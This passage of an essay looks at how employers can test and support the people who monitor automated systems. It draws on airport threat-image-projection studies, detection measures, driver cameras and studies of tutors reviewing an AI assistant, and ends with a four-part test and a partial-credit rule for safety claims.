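Airports use planted threats to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. The X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 per cent of bags, so screeners see threats much more often than they otherwise would.

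In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) checked whether screeners' scores on planted threats reflect how well they detect real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of success in the covert tests.

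A single person's score needs many planted threats before it is reliable, meaning that the differences between people's scores mostly reflect real differences in ability. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.7 chance still accounts for 30 per cent of the variation between scores. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula predicted how it grows. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

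new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On average, screeners needed to see 125 planted threats in half a year for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.8, the minimum that experts recommend if a low score has consequences for the person, required 214. Reaching 0.9 required 481, more than most screeners saw. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which partly reflect luck if the screeners see too few planted threats.

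Scores on planted items can also overstate how well screeners detect real threats. In the covert tests, screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. According to an earlier study, about a third of planted images look unrealistic, and screeners may come to recognise images they have seen before. If screeners found 90 per cent of planted items but 79 per cent of real ones, an employer who trusted the first figure would expect them to miss 10 real items in 100, when they would miss 21. Screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat.

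A detection rate also needs a false alarm rate beside it, since a monitor who stops the machine every minute will catch nearly everything. Recent studies of screening favour a measure called d<sub>a</sub>, according to Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. With H as the share of threats detected and F as the share of harmless bags wrongly rejected, it is approximately:

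d<sub>a</sub> = 1.21 × [z(H) − 0.6 z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who catches 80 per cent of threats and rejects 10 per cent of harmless bags scores about 1.95, while someone who catches 90 per cent and rejects 30 per cent scores 1.94. They are about equally good at telling threats from harmless bags, but the second person is more willing to reject a bag.

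Other employers could borrow the method. Waymo could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests it sends its assistants. Planting failures for safety drivers is harder and would require a simulator or test track, since nobody should stage a near-collision on a public road. To score each monitor on 100 planted failures every six months, an employer would need to plant one every ten working hours. In the earlier example, a real failure comes once in 2,000 hours, so monitors would see 200 planted failures for every real one. Seeing failures that often should keep them more alert, so their scores would be accurate only as long as the employer kept planting failures.

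### Watch the monitor

A camera like the one Uber installed after the Tempe crash can detect when the person monitoring the system looks away and sound an alert. It addresses the lapses that seem easiest to blame people for, and does so before anyone gets hurt.

A camera helps less with the lapses that even careful people have. Someone can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and the camera will record them as attentive. It also can't help a monitor who sees the problem but doesn't understand it or has no power to act. A recording is useless if nobody looks at it, as Uber's experience before the crash shows. Paying a supervisor to watch the recordings all day would create another monitoring job, so software has to pick out the moments worth reviewing.

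The surveillance adds stress. A monitor who is already bored and strained also has to worry about glancing at a mirror for too long, and may concentrate on satisfying the camera instead of watching the road. How much stress this adds probably depends on what the employer does with the recordings. A chime that only the driver hears works like a seat-belt warning, whereas a daily report goes to a manager who can dismiss the driver. Monitors will have good reason to resent such reports if the company won't pay for a second person or a safe stop.

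A reasonable compromise is to alert the monitor first and involve a supervisor only if the alerts continue. Cameras leave the rest of the job as hard as it was, though a company may be tempted to start with them because they are cheaper than redesigning the machine.

### Give monitors authority and a reason to care

A monitor needs the right to stop the machine without penalty, even when the stop turns out to be needless. Suppose a stop costs $20 in delays and a crash costs $1 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above one in 50,000. If a monitor stops the machine at exactly that level of risk, 49,999 of every 50,000 stops will be needless, even though the monitor is doing the job properly. An employer that penalizes needless stops pushes monitors to accept more risk than it should want. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, raise a similar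 worry about productivity targets that reward reviewers for accepting a machine's output quickly.

Monitors also need some control over their workload. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* concludes from the four-month airport study that 30 to 40 minutes of screening seems feasible "if security officers can stop early when their concentration wanes". This condition matters because it makes safety depend partly on the screeners' own judgement. Remote operators and safety drivers need the same right to stop early, without losing pay.

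Blame-free reporting helps an employer learn about things it can't easily find out otherwise, such as near misses, confusing alarms and monitors who have stopped looking. Planted failures can also be used without blame. An employer who only wants to know how well the arrangement works can pool the results and leave out the names, so that nobody has to worry about a personal score. If each of 1,000 monitors gets one planted failure and they catch 920, the true rate is probably between 90 and 94 per cent.

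How a company pays its monitors probably matters more than how much. It should pay for breaks and practice, so that nobody skips them, and should not pay by the number of cases cleared.

People who monitor automated systems may see little point in the work, even when their working conditions are good. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom, but one called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They disliked the repetition and didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

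In the ninth week the researchers changed the software, and tutors valued being able to choose which conversations to review and to share interesting ones with colleagues. They were still unsure whether their comments mattered, and had reason to be, because the researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for work that has no visible effect. The study had only eight tutors and didn't measure whether those who liked the work better also caught more errors. Still, telling monitors what their interventions achieved takes little effort.

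A design that suits the person monitoring a system can make the system less safe. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. When they designed their own software, some removed the "accept" button so that reviewers would act only on grades that looked wrong. This makes the work more bearable, but any grade the reviewer overlooks goes through automatically, whereas a safe stop would hold it until someone approved it. Automatic approval may be acceptable for homework grades, but it would be a poor way to approve chemotherapy.

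### A test for employers

An employer who relies on a monitor should be able to show that the monitor can do the job. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitors must have the right information, notice the relevant part of it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, and there must be an action that would work in the circumstances. The researchers turned these conditions into a template for documenting an oversight arrangement and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility in a way that might leave each relying on the other.

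The template has no pass mark, so an employer could fill it in and still not know whether to rely on its monitors. A pass mark can be worked out from the number of misses that would be acceptable:

required detection rate = 1 − (acceptable misses / dangerous failures that reach the monitors)

If five misses a year are acceptable in the example of 1,000 failures, the required rate depends heavily on the machine.

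| Share of failures the safe stop handles | Failures that reach the monitors | Detection rate the monitors need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99.5 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 200 | 97.5 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 50 | 90 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 10 | 50 per cent |
| 99.5 per cent | 5 | None |

Someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable, and the people at risk should have a say in it. Once that is settled, an employer should pass four checks before it relies on a monitor:

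1. **Required rate.** The employer has worked out what share of dangerous failures its monitors must catch, and has published it or given it to a regulator.
2. **Measured rate.** Planted failures show that monitors reach this rate under real conditions, including the last hours of a night shift and the busiest hour of the week. They don't know when a test is coming, and the employer also measures false alarms.
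3. **Time.** Even slow responders can notice, understand and act before it is too late. The employer counts a correct response that comes too late as a miss.
4. **Authority.** Monitors can stop or change what the machine does, the machine can't work around them, and those who have made needless stops have not suffered for it.

An employer has to pass all four, because a strength in one can't make up for a weakness in another. Suppose that monitors notice 95 per cent of failures, respond in time to 90 per cent of those, and can prevent harm in 80 per cent of those they respond to in time. They would then prevent only 68 per cent of the harm.

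The measured rate should be high enough to allow for chance. The 920 catches in 1,000 planted failures would only just meet a required rate of 90 per cent, because the true rate could be that low. The airport results suggest that people do worse with real threats than with planted ones, so a careful employer would want a higher score. A required rate of 99.5 per cent is almost out of reach, because monitors would have to catch every one of about 600 planted failures before the employer could be 95 per cent confident that they met it. None of the screeners, testers or radiologists in the studies described so far came anywhere near that.

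Uber would have failed this test in Tempe, because it had not measured how many hazards its drivers caught. It therefore had no right to rely on its drivers, but that doesn't clear Vasquez, who had the authority to brake and would have had time to do so if she had been watching.

### When the test fails

An employer whose monitors fail the test can improve the job and measure again. If they keep failing, it should stop counting on them when it argues to regulators and the public that the system is safe enough to use. In the example, a company whose safe stop works 95 per cent of the time would then have to admit to 50 dangerous failures a year instead of five. If 50 is too many, it should improve the machine or stop using it. This prevents the company from relying on monitors to catch failures they can't catch, and from blaming them later.

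Waymo made a claim of this kind in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which makes its software responsible for every driving decision. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin shows that making the software responsible is not enough to leave people out of a safety claim. If a person's reply can send a car into danger, the company also has to show that the cars are safe enough when staff give wrong answers as often as they do in tests.

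A company can take monitors out of the claim but keep them on as a useful backstop. Monitors who catch only 60 per cent of failures fail a test that requires 90, but they still prevent 30 of the 50 a year. The company can treat whatever they catch as a bonus.

If monitors are treated as a bonus, a company gets no credit for them in its safety claim, and 1,000 salaries are expensive. Many companies would probably cut the monitors as soon as the claim no longer depended on them, and more people would get hurt. A better rule is to give partial credit based on the detection rate a company has measured. With no monitors, the safe stop in the example would have to handle 99.5 per cent of failures to keep dangerous misses down to five a year. With monitors shown to catch 60 per cent, it would have to handle 98.75 per cent. That gives the company a financial reason to keep the monitors and make their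 job easier. Monitors whose detection rate nobody has measured, or who lack the time or authority to act, should earn no credit.

A company that claims partial credit for its monitors has to subtract the harm they do. A person who can overrule a machine will sometimes overrule it when it is right, and Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors and biases. If monitors prevent 30 dangerous failures a year and cause 10, the company should claim credit for 20. In some jobs, monitors may cause more failures than they prevent, in which case removing them would improve safety.
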